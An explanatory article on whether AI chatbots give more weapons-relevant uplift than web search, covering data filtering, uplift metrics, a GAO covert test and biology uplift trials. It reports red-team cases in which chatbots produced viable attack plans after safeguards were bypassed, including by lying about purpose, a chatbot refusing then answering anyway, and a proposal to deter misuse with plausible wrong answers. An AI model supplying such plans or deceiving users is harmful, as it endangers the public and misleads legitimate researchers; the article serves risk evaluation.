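# Dangerous weapons information from AI chatbots, compared with web search and controls on training data

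## What do search engines, chatbots and information controls each do?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Much of their training text comes from the public web, which includes a good deal of biology, chemistry and physics that could help somebody make a weapon. Researchers and governments therefore want to know whether chatbots make that knowledge easier to get than web search already does, and how much developers can change this by choosing what a model is trained on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

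### Retrieval and generation

A search engine finds documents that other people wrote. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. First, because the web has no central register, automated programs called crawlers find new pages by following links from pages Google already knows. Google then analyses the text, images and video on each page and stores the results in an index, a database spread over thousands of computers. When a user types a query, Google finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, such as the user's language and location. Pages drop out at every stage. A site owner can forbid crawling, a login can keep the crawler out, and Google does not promise to index any page. The searcher gets a list of links and must still read the pages, decide which to believe and fit the information together.

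A language model works from numbers instead of stored pages. It is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. In pre-training, the developer's software has the model predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights slightly when a prediction is off. In post-training, the developer trains the model on chosen examples and rewards the kinds of answer it wants, which is also how a model learns to refuse some requests. The model uses its weights to compose each answer piece by piece, and the answer may match no existing document. It can therefore combine scattered information into one answer fitted to the user's question, which is called synthesis. It can also produce fluent falsehoods, and the user has no source page to check them against.

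The information a model can draw on depends heavily on its training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text written no later than that year. The researchers tested it and other "historical" models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A right answer about an event after a model's cutoff would mean that later text was in its training data. On one measure the models generally kept to their cutoffs, but the researchers did not think that measure could rule out leakage, so they also asked the models to recall each event directly. Showing that a model knows nothing about a subject takes work, even when the subject is as easy to define as "everything after a certain date".

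The products people use combine retrieval and generation. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with web access and with filters that screen questions and answers. Google's search engine now shows AI-written answers above or alongside its links, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant pages from the index and a model writes a reply based on them. The model may also send out related queries. In Google's example, when a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A chatbot can therefore fetch a fact that is missing from its weights, and people using a search engine may be reading text written by a model without realizing it.

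### Three kinds of information, three kinds of leak

Hazardous information comes in three kinds. Some is openly published, in the sense that a textbook or encyclopedia gives the whole of it in one place. Some is published but scattered: each piece is public, in a journal article here and an equipment manual there, and no page puts the pieces together. The rest is restricted, because a government has classified it, because export rules limit who may receive it, or because whoever holds it never published it. (Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing a task or being shown it, sits awkwardly outside this scheme, since much of it never becomes text at all.)

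When people say that a chatbot "leaked" something dangerous, they can mean different things. The simplest is repetition, in which the model reproduces for a user part of a restricted document that it memorised from its training data. This can only happen if the secret was in the training data.

A chatbot gathers scattered public information into a usable whole, which saves the user time and provides expertise. In spring 2026, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, covertly tested four chatbots. They reported in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had put it together within hours instead of weeks or months.

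A model can also work out something that no source states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between well-known cities and five places identified only by code numbers. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. When asked afterwards, the model could identify "City 50337" as Paris and say what people eat there.

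The researchers chose the task as a stand-in for censoring training data. If a developer deletes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact, hints may survive in other documents, and a model might recover the fact from them. It is uncertain how well the task represents that situation. The model already knew a great deal about Paris, the hints were numerous and all supported the same answer, and the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models faced complicated patterns. But the newer GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and both models are now several generations old.

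When a chatbot's answer matches a classified fact, the chatbot may have memorised the fact, assembled it from public sources, inferred it or guessed. The remedies differ, but the answer alone is not enough to determine which of these happened.

### Where access can be controlled

People can restrict information at four points before it reaches a chatbot's user: publication, search indexing, training and answering.

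Withholding a document from publication is the most thorough measure, because search engines then can't index it and models can't memorise it. This has to happen before the document is released, since its author can later take down the original but not the copies. Even if the document is never published, somebody may still be able to reconstruct its contents from public sources.

Search indexing is easier to reverse and correspondingly weaker. A site owner can add a "noindex" instruction, and Google will drop the page from its results, but anyone who has the address can still open it. Removing a page from search also has no effect on a model that has already trained on it. Google gives site owners a separate control, Google-Extended, to limit the training of the models behind its AI answers. In June 2026 it began testing a third, announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website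 owners*, which keeps a site out of those answers but leaves it in the ordinary results and has no effect on training. Site owners decide whether to use these controls, so the controls help only when the person who put up a hazardous page wants fewer people to find it.

At the training stage, the model's developer decides what information to exclude, mainly by filtering the data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out documents containing proxies for knowledge about biological threats, trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections, and compared the knowledge in the resulting models. Filtering is difficult partly because a modern training collection holds at least hundreds of millions of documents. It can keep knowledge out of a new model's weights, but it cannot remove knowledge from existing models or stop a chatbot with web access from finding the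 excluded material online.

A deployed model's safeguards are the last chance to stop it from giving a user dangerous information. Developers train models to refuse some requests. They also filter questions and answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The great advantage of these safeguards is that a developer can tighten them within days, without retraining the model from scratch. But they sometimes fail, and nobody can take back an answer that a user has already read.

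These safeguards also depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer then cannot revoke existing copies and by default does not see what people do with them. Users can also train the refusals away. For such models, the choice of training data is nearly the last control the developer has, which explains much of the interest in filtering.

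### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group a chatbot and the web, giving a second group only the web, and comparing how many people in each group succeed.

There are two natural ways to compare them. One is to divide the first success rate by the second, which gives the risk ratio; a value of 1 means no difference. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio of this form as the standard measure, with web search and other common tools allowed in the baseline. The other is to subtract, which gives a difference in percentage points. The two can leave very different impressions. Suppose that researchers ask people to fold paper, either into a simple crane or into an elaborate dragon, and find the following (all the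 figures are invented):

| Task | Web only | With chatbot | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 20 |
| Crane | 30% | 90% | 3 | 60 points | 600 |

Both are threefold improvements, but the chatbot turns the crane from a task most people fail into one nearly everybody manages, while nearly everybody still fails at the dragon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A small increase can still matter if the harm is severe. Twenty more successes per thousand people hardly matter when the task is making a dragon, but would matter very much for a task that could kill thousands.

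The highest possible ratio depends on how many people succeed with the web alone. If 30% do, the ratio can't exceed about 3.3, even if everyone with the chatbot succeeds, whereas if 1% do, it could reach 100. If nobody in the web group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true success rate is zero, but a trial observes only a sample. When none of 50 people succeed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. A careful study gives both success rates and the number of people in each group, so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

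It should also state what it means by "uplift", because usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses it for the help that bad actors might get with real harmful tasks. When OpenAI has used the word, it has meant the improvement of one model over an earlier one, compared without human participants.

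### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already available from the web, books, other people and other models. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this idea because researchers were arguing about different questions. One researcher could show that an open-weight model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, another could reply that the same information was on the internet, and both would be right. Under the framework, analysts first identify the threat and describe the existing risk and defences. They then present evidence of the risk the model adds, assess how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses of misuse and judged six incomplete. A report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency,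 took the same general approach, comparing open-weight models with closed ones and with other technologies.

A trial can measure uplift, or how much better people perform, but marginal risk also depends on how many people would try, what obstacles they would still face afterwards and how much damage a success would do.

Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In the paper crane example, suppose that 30% of people succeed with web pages alone, 80% with last year's chatbot and 90% with this year's. The new chatbot triples the success rate compared with the web, but adds ten points compared with its predecessor, a ratio of about 1.1. A company could truthfully report either figure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list baselines that developers have used, including human performance,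 earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. In a review of company safety policies, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI.

It is reasonable to count existing models when judging the risk of a new one, because holding back a chatbot may protect nobody if a rival's equally capable one is already on the market. Some companies have written this into their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes provisions that let a developer relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. But if every developer reasons this way, each release looks like a small step from the last, and nobody reports the total increase in risk. The *International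 AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators need a fixed limit on tolerable risk before they can safely rely on such comparisons. That seems right, because comparing a model with existing ones can show how much risk it adds, but not whether the total has become too large.

Search pages now carry AI-written answers, so a trial group told to use ordinary search gets a language model's help whether or not it asked for any. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers handed out laptops and phones and used firewalls to block every language-model tool they knew of for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries on search engines. Members of that group could read online forums but not post in them. Other studies limit their comparison group to "2023 level online resources". *STREAM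 (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that such a group may still get AI help, because models now write part of the web and participants can open a chatbot at home. This would usually make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is. A comparison group with no AI help shows only what AI adds to the older web. Measuring what a chatbot adds for a person searching in 2026 requires a comparison group that keeps the AI summaries, and the measured benefit should be smaller.

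## How does asking a chatbot differ from searching the web?

Chatbots and search engines rely on much of the same public text, so they differ mainly in how much work the user has to do. A harmless example illustrates most of this difference. Suppose the water in someone's 60-litre aquarium has turned cloudy, two fish have died since Monday, and the others are gasping at the surface.

### Rescuing an aquarium

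The owner first tries a search engine that shows only links. A search for "fish gasping at surface" brings up pages listing several possible causes, such as too little oxygen, water that is too warm, ammonia, and gill parasites. A search for cloudy water brings up other pages with other causes. On one of them, the owner reads that fish give off ammonia, which is poisonous to them, and that bacteria in the filter break it down. A different page, about cleaning filters, has a warning not to replace all the filter material at once, because most of the bacteria go out with it. Together the two pages explain the problem, but the owner, who replaced all the filter material last week, would look for the second page only if they already suspected the answer.

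With a chatbot, the owner describes the situation in a paragraph and happens to mention the new filter. The chatbot connects the missing bacteria to the ammonia and the ammonia to the gasping, and suggests a test kit to confirm it. This synthesis helps here because the owner didn't need to know which facts belonged together.

A chatbot can also fit its reply to the owner's circumstances. Aquarium writers address everyone who keeps fish, so they give general rules, such as how much water conditioner to add per litre. A chatbot can work out the dose for the owner's tank and suggest what to do tonight if the shop is shut until morning. These steps aren't difficult, but they are where beginners make mistakes.

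If the owner then gets stuck on a step, they can ask a follow-up question and the chatbot will take the earlier messages into account, whereas someone searching the web has to start again with a new query. How much this helps depends on the user, though. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot about politics, concluded that users' engagement and sense of political efficacy mattered more for learning than the chatbot's explanations did.

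Many chatbots can also read images. The owner can photograph the test tube from the ammonia kit and ask what the liquid's colour means. A search engine can find similar pictures, but the owner has to compare them with the tube. Images are most useful when a beginner can't describe the problem in words, which is common in physical work.

A chatbot also saves time. The owner might have a plan within ten minutes of opening it, whereas searching could take the whole evening. Most of the saving comes from the other differences, because the owner reads fewer pages, takes fewer wrong turns and does no sums. The saving should therefore be small for a question that a single page can answer, and large for a problem with many parts.

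### Where searching has the advantage

Now suppose the owner took the photograph under a yellow lamp. The chatbot misreads the colour, says the water is safe and recommends a treatment for parasites, as fluently as it gave the good advice before. On a forum, the owner might have found three people disagreeing about the diagnosis, which would have shown that it was uncertain.

The missing sources make such errors harder to catch. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* contrasts a chatbot's single answer with a list of diverse sources. With such a list, a searcher can check who wrote a page, when, and whether anyone else agrees. A chatbot with web access may attach links to its answer, but these only help a user who opens them and checks that the pages support the answer. An expert can often spot a bad answer without sources, so missing sources hurt beginners more, and beginners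 are also the people helped most when a chatbot combines information for them.

Chatbots also refuse some requests, whereas search engines rarely do. People with everyday questions are unlikely to notice this. Someone with a dangerous request may have to try many times, but so may a student or toxicologist with an innocent one, because the two requests can be worded the same way.

Finally, a hosted chatbot's developer can keep records of what people ask. In an earlier assessment of generative AI, GAO reported that commercial developers monitor their models for improper use after release, and that one collects information from users who break its policies and bars them from the model. Monitoring picks up some attempts to build weapons. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in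 Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Search companies keep records too, but a search query is usually a few words long, while a conversation may set out what the person wants, what equipment they have and where they are stuck. These details help the chatbot fit its answer to the user, but they are also evidence if the user is planning a crime. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid this record-keeping, so it does not deter them.

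### The covert test of four chatbots

GAO tested chatbots on a harmful task after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to describe how people could misuse commercially available AI in ways that threaten national security and the economy. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, one in which an attacker uses a homemade bomb to kill many people and one in which an attacker damages the electrical grid. It picked the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Its staff then sent the prompts without telling the companies.

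Each of the four chatbots took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its report, released on November 18, 2026, withheld the prompts and the most sensitive results and did not identify which chatbot produced which results.

Every platform at some point denied a request, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO's staff got past the safeguards every time. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO recalled discussing more than 300 of the prompts with one of the companies. Its representatives counted about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. But Walsh said, "We got the nefarious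 information that we were after." Both accounts can be true, because safeguards that block most requests will slow a user down, but someone who keeps trying may need only a few of the answers.

Nobody carried out the plans, so GAO assessed their viability through background research, site visits and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts of the plans its staff could safely check. ABC News reported that one of these experts was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that investigators found roads in the wrong place in one case and an obstacle on the ground that would have caused difficulties in another. GAO still considered both plans workable, and a plan can work despite some errors, especially if the person using it visits the site.

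GAO said the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. (Secrecy law, too, sometimes treats a collection of public facts differently from the individual facts.) However, GAO's overview of its method describes no comparison group that attempted the same tasks with web search alone. The 12 hours were measured, but "weeks or months" appears to be a judgement about how long the work would otherwise take. It may well be a good judgement, since GAO had consulted people who know the subject. The test showed that people could get such plans from chatbots, but not how long they would have needed without them or how many would have succeeded, which a risk ratio requires.

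The test was also small, with GAO running it only once on each of four platforms. If each attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen, so these results do not establish that the chatbots nearly always produce a workable plan. They are also weak evidence about which chatbot is safest, because two were tested on one scenario and two on the other. The users were government investigators who could call on experts, so they probably don't represent an isolated novice well.

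The four companies replied in statements that GAO printed with the report. Anthropic, which makes Claude, conceded that persistent testers can extract harmful answers by lying about why they want them, and wrote that it took the finding seriously. It added that it could not verify GAO's results, Mascaro reported, and it disputed the comparison between the models. It designs its safeguards in layers because it assumes that somebody can defeat any single one. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had strengthened their products since the spring, which GAO's test of the earlier versions can't confirm.

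### Looking up facts and making plans

Researchers have directly compared chatbots with web search on a much milder subject, political knowledge. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The trial that compared chatbots with search had 1,147 participants. Among another 1,711 participants, instructing a chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter the user's opinions did not change the result.

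Participants in one study rated their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, half of them true and half false, on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again. On the topics they had researched, both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of doing research was 0.26 and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The estimate falls within that range, but the interval extends beyond it on both sides, so either tool could still have a modest advantage.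 Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, about 10% less than the 19.8 minutes searchers took.

Taylor and Richey found a similar result in an American study, *AI chatbots and political learning*. They gave people ChatGPT, Google Search or no help in two nationally representative experiments, one about crime rates and one about vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help but not substantively more than Google users, although they understood the material better.

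The British trial found a saving of two minutes out of twenty, far smaller than GAO's reduction from months to hours. Part of the gap may be because the British trial measured the saving, while GAO seems to have estimated it. The tasks were also very different. Participants in the political trials already knew what they had to find out, and a single good page is enough for most such questions, so there is little for a chatbot to assemble. In the aquarium example, the owner had to discover which questions to ask. An attack plan has many more parts that depend on one another, so a choice made at one stage changes what will work later.

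Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long task. Suppose one tool gives people the right answer 90% of the time and another 95%. If a plan has ten steps and every step has to be right, the first tool produces a sound plan about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten) and the second about 60%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody notices and fixes them, which is too pessimistic for most real projects. If the chatbot is the less accurate tool, its confident errors compound in the same way, and it should do worst on complex plans.

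There is some evidence that chatbots help more as questions get harder. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums, and gave others a traditional digital guide. The chatbot improved people's ability to answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident. Since it drew on the official guide, the improvement probably came from how people accessed the information rather than from extra facts. But the study compared the chatbot with a voter guide rather than the whole web, and it tested answering questions rather than planning, so controlled trials of planning give more direct evidence.

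### The scientists' transcripts

In April 2026 a dispute began over what chatbots can offer expert users. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper, in which chatbots discussed how to obtain biological material, make it into a weapon and release it. Some of the scientists had tested models for AI companies. A conversation with an unreleased model had shaken David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the newspaper. The model's maker later added safeguards, but Relman thought them insufficient.

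Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, ChatGPT refused a request because the information would be too easy to misuse, then largely answered it anyway. Another scientist, who was anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research for a laboratory protocol and received about 8,000 words. He found mistakes in the response but thought it could still have significantly helped somebody with bad intentions.

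The companies disagreed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the newspaper that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Google's own biologists had judged that some of the Gemini answers, from an earlier model, contained only public and harmless information, but a spokesperson also said that the newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what somebody would need in order to act. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.)

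These replies contain two separate arguments. The first, that the information is already public, is weak on its own because finding the pieces and fitting them together still takes work. The second, that the answers would not get anyone far in practice, is stronger, but nobody can settle it by reading transcripts because it depends on what the user can already do and what obstacles remain.

The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to fine clocks and doubted that an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and reassemble it. Like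 Kuhn, though, he worried about experienced people using chatbots.

So at least two of these experts were more concerned about people with training than about complete beginners. That fits how the scientists got the transcripts, since they knew what to ask and could tell which answers were good. A novice using the same chatbot might have got less from it or followed its mistakes. People who wanted to warn the public also selected the conversations, and the newspaper withheld the most sensitive details, so outsiders can't check the judgements. The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards failed on particular occasions, but much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody gave comparable scientists the same tasks with only a search engine.

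### Search pages that answer the question

AI summaries on search pages also complicate these comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues called their search group a "no-AI" condition, but acknowledged that most search engines now offer AI-written summaries. They also did not study the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web. Their trial therefore compared older kinds of search and chatbot that many people no longer use.

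An AI summary gives the searcher some of a chatbot's advantages. If the aquarium owner types "cloudy water fish gasping", the summary may combine a page about ammonia with a page about filters and save a lot of reading. But the query leaves out the new filter and the size of the tank, so the summary can't be tailored as closely as a chatbot's answer to a whole paragraph. The summary can also be wrong while sounding just as confident as a chatbot, although the ordinary links still appear below it. Chatbots with web access have meanwhile gained some of the strengths of search, such as recent information and links to sources. The name of the product matters less to the user than whether it combines sources, how much it takes into account about the user's situation and whether the user can check the result.

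Real cases can also involve both chatbots and web search. After police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting an attack, a lead investigator told The New York Times that the man had sought advice from both ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already accessible online. Even if that is right, it is unclear how much the AI-written answers helped him find and use it. He would not fit either group in a trial that compares a chatbot with an AI-free web, and neither would many people who now look up ordinary questions.

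## Do people plan better with a chatbot than with web search alone?

Two trials published in 2024 found little difference. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND had 36 people of varying expertise write plans for a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those written with the other scored slightly higher. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

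RAND's participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. Their results could therefore mean that the models had little useful information, or that refusals kept participants from getting it. OpenAI reduced this problem by supplying a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. OpenAI still found only small differences, so refusals probably don't fully explain RAND's result. But both studies were small and could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

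Everyone who has run such a trial since has faced the same choice of whether to leave on the safeguards that make the model refuse requests. Leaving them on shows what people can get from a product, while turning them off shows what someone could get from the model by bypassing the safeguards, stealing the weights or downloading an open-weight version.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Newer models produced a much larger difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The study came from Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats.

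The study had 57 participants. Ten had degrees in subjects outside science and engineering, such as English and film, and answered six sets of biology questions. They alternated between working with and without the models, so each person served partly as their own comparison. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They worked on two sets of longer computing tasks, and most did only one task, either with or without the models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for the shorter questions to 13 hours for the longest task. The internet-only participants searched through Google's "Web" tab so that they wouldn't see AI summaries.

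Zhang and colleagues report that novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers, so it doesn't mean that novices with the models were right 4.16 times as often. They were right about three and a half times as often, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a gain of roughly 12 percentage points, and novices with the models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

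Those are averages over very different tasks. On some of them the benefit was far larger, and on one there was none:

| Task | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Questions on laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| Computing task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | not tested |
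| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | not tested |

The scores in the first row are very low partly because of how the answers were marked. Each virology question listed several statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it selected every true statement and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The internet-only novices, at 5.1%, did little better than guessing. A baseline this low inflates any ratio, but a gain of more than 22 points is still large, and the wrong answers from novices with the models were also closer to correct.

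Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The exception was a test of general molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with chatbots 25.3%. The experts could search the web but not use a model, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The scores of novices with only web search hardly changed as they worked, but experts know what to look for and might have made better use of the extra time. It is safer to conclude that chatbots brought novices into the experts' range than that they made novices better than experts.

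### Why assisted novices did worse than the models

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. On a set of practical research questions, it scored 61% and they scored 42%. Assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model alone.

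Most of the novices (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when different models disagreed. A beginner who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may reject the right one, and novices who deferred more to the models did tend to score higher. Deferring works well on an exam where the model is usually right, but less well for a long plan, where errors compound. The novices were also not good at judging when they were right. When they said they were 100% confident, those with chatbots averaged about 45% and those without averaged about 35%.

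Because of this gap, a developer also can't predict how well a novice will do with a model from the model's own test score. People may get better at using chatbots with practice, so the benefit could grow even if the models don't improve.

### How far to trust the result

In the long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the relevant method, and the internet-only group did as well as the group with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving participants the paper meant they had to read rather than search, which fits the idea that chatbots help mainly by finding and combining information. This is weak evidence, though, because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the idea is right, chatbots should give less of an advantage to a person who already knows which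 paper to read.

A more general weakness is that the groups were small. Although the ten people without science backgrounds answered about 200 questions between them, ten people are too few to represent novices well. Some participants had experience testing language models and writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the chatbots than an ordinary beginner would. Most of those who answered the questions were hourly staff at Scale AI who got no bonus for right answers, and a determined attacker would presumably try harder, with or without a chatbot.

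Participants know whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may expect to do badly and give up sooner, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. Other flaws would make the benefit look smaller. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out that some internet-only participants used a model elsewhere, and a few participants found questions from two of the sets posted online. I expect these problems to shift the estimate somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the virology questions.

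The harder problem is that most questions had one known correct answer, and test-takers didn't need to decide what to ask. The virology test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The study is strong evidence that chatbots help beginners answer difficult written questions about biology, but only indirect evidence about whether they help people plan an attack.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and infer that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But many of the questions were ones that an ordinary biologist might ask, and a well-designed safeguard should let those through. The figure also comes from a language model that labelled participants' notes. It recorded model refusals for about 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no model to use, so its labels deserve some caution.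 In its summary of the study, Scale AI suggests that plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions might deter people better than refusals, which prompt them to look elsewhere. Such answers would also mislead any legitimate researcher who asked the same questions.

### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Anthropic has tested whole plans instead of single answers, and it publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. Zhang and colleagues describe its 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as showing notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, though they note that such studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. In the model's *System card* (2025), the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful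 help.

It then tested more skilled people on a harder task. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and also checked 18 critical steps, where any mistake would make the whole procedure fail. In the first of these trials, later in 2025, people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet.

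In spring 2026, Anthropic repeated the trial with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It used a version of Mythos Preview without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The number of fatal errors compares as follows:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average fatal errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (2025 trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
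| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than an internet-only group of six, but the size of the difference is less clear. A secondary account gives average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. Those figures are not in the card's written results, which list the number of fatal errors and give no average for the internet-only group. The averages may come from the accompanying chart, but until somebody confirms that, it is better to rely on the error counts.

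No participant produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview still had two fatal errors, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 fatal errors per protocol would be notable. The model improved the protocols, but none of them would have worked. The value of that improvement depends on who uses the protocol next, because a specialist might find and repair the remaining errors, while a beginner would not know they were there. Anthropic adds that even a protocol with a perfect score would be hard to carry out, which laboratory trials would have to test.

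The table also shows how noisy these trials are. People with Opus 4.6 made an average of 1.0 more fatal errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours, and with ten people in a group, a couple of strong biologists can change the average. People with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer errors on average than people with Opus 4.6, but with this much noise it would be rash to infer a trend from three results.

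Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, though there were only five attempts. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding about novices.

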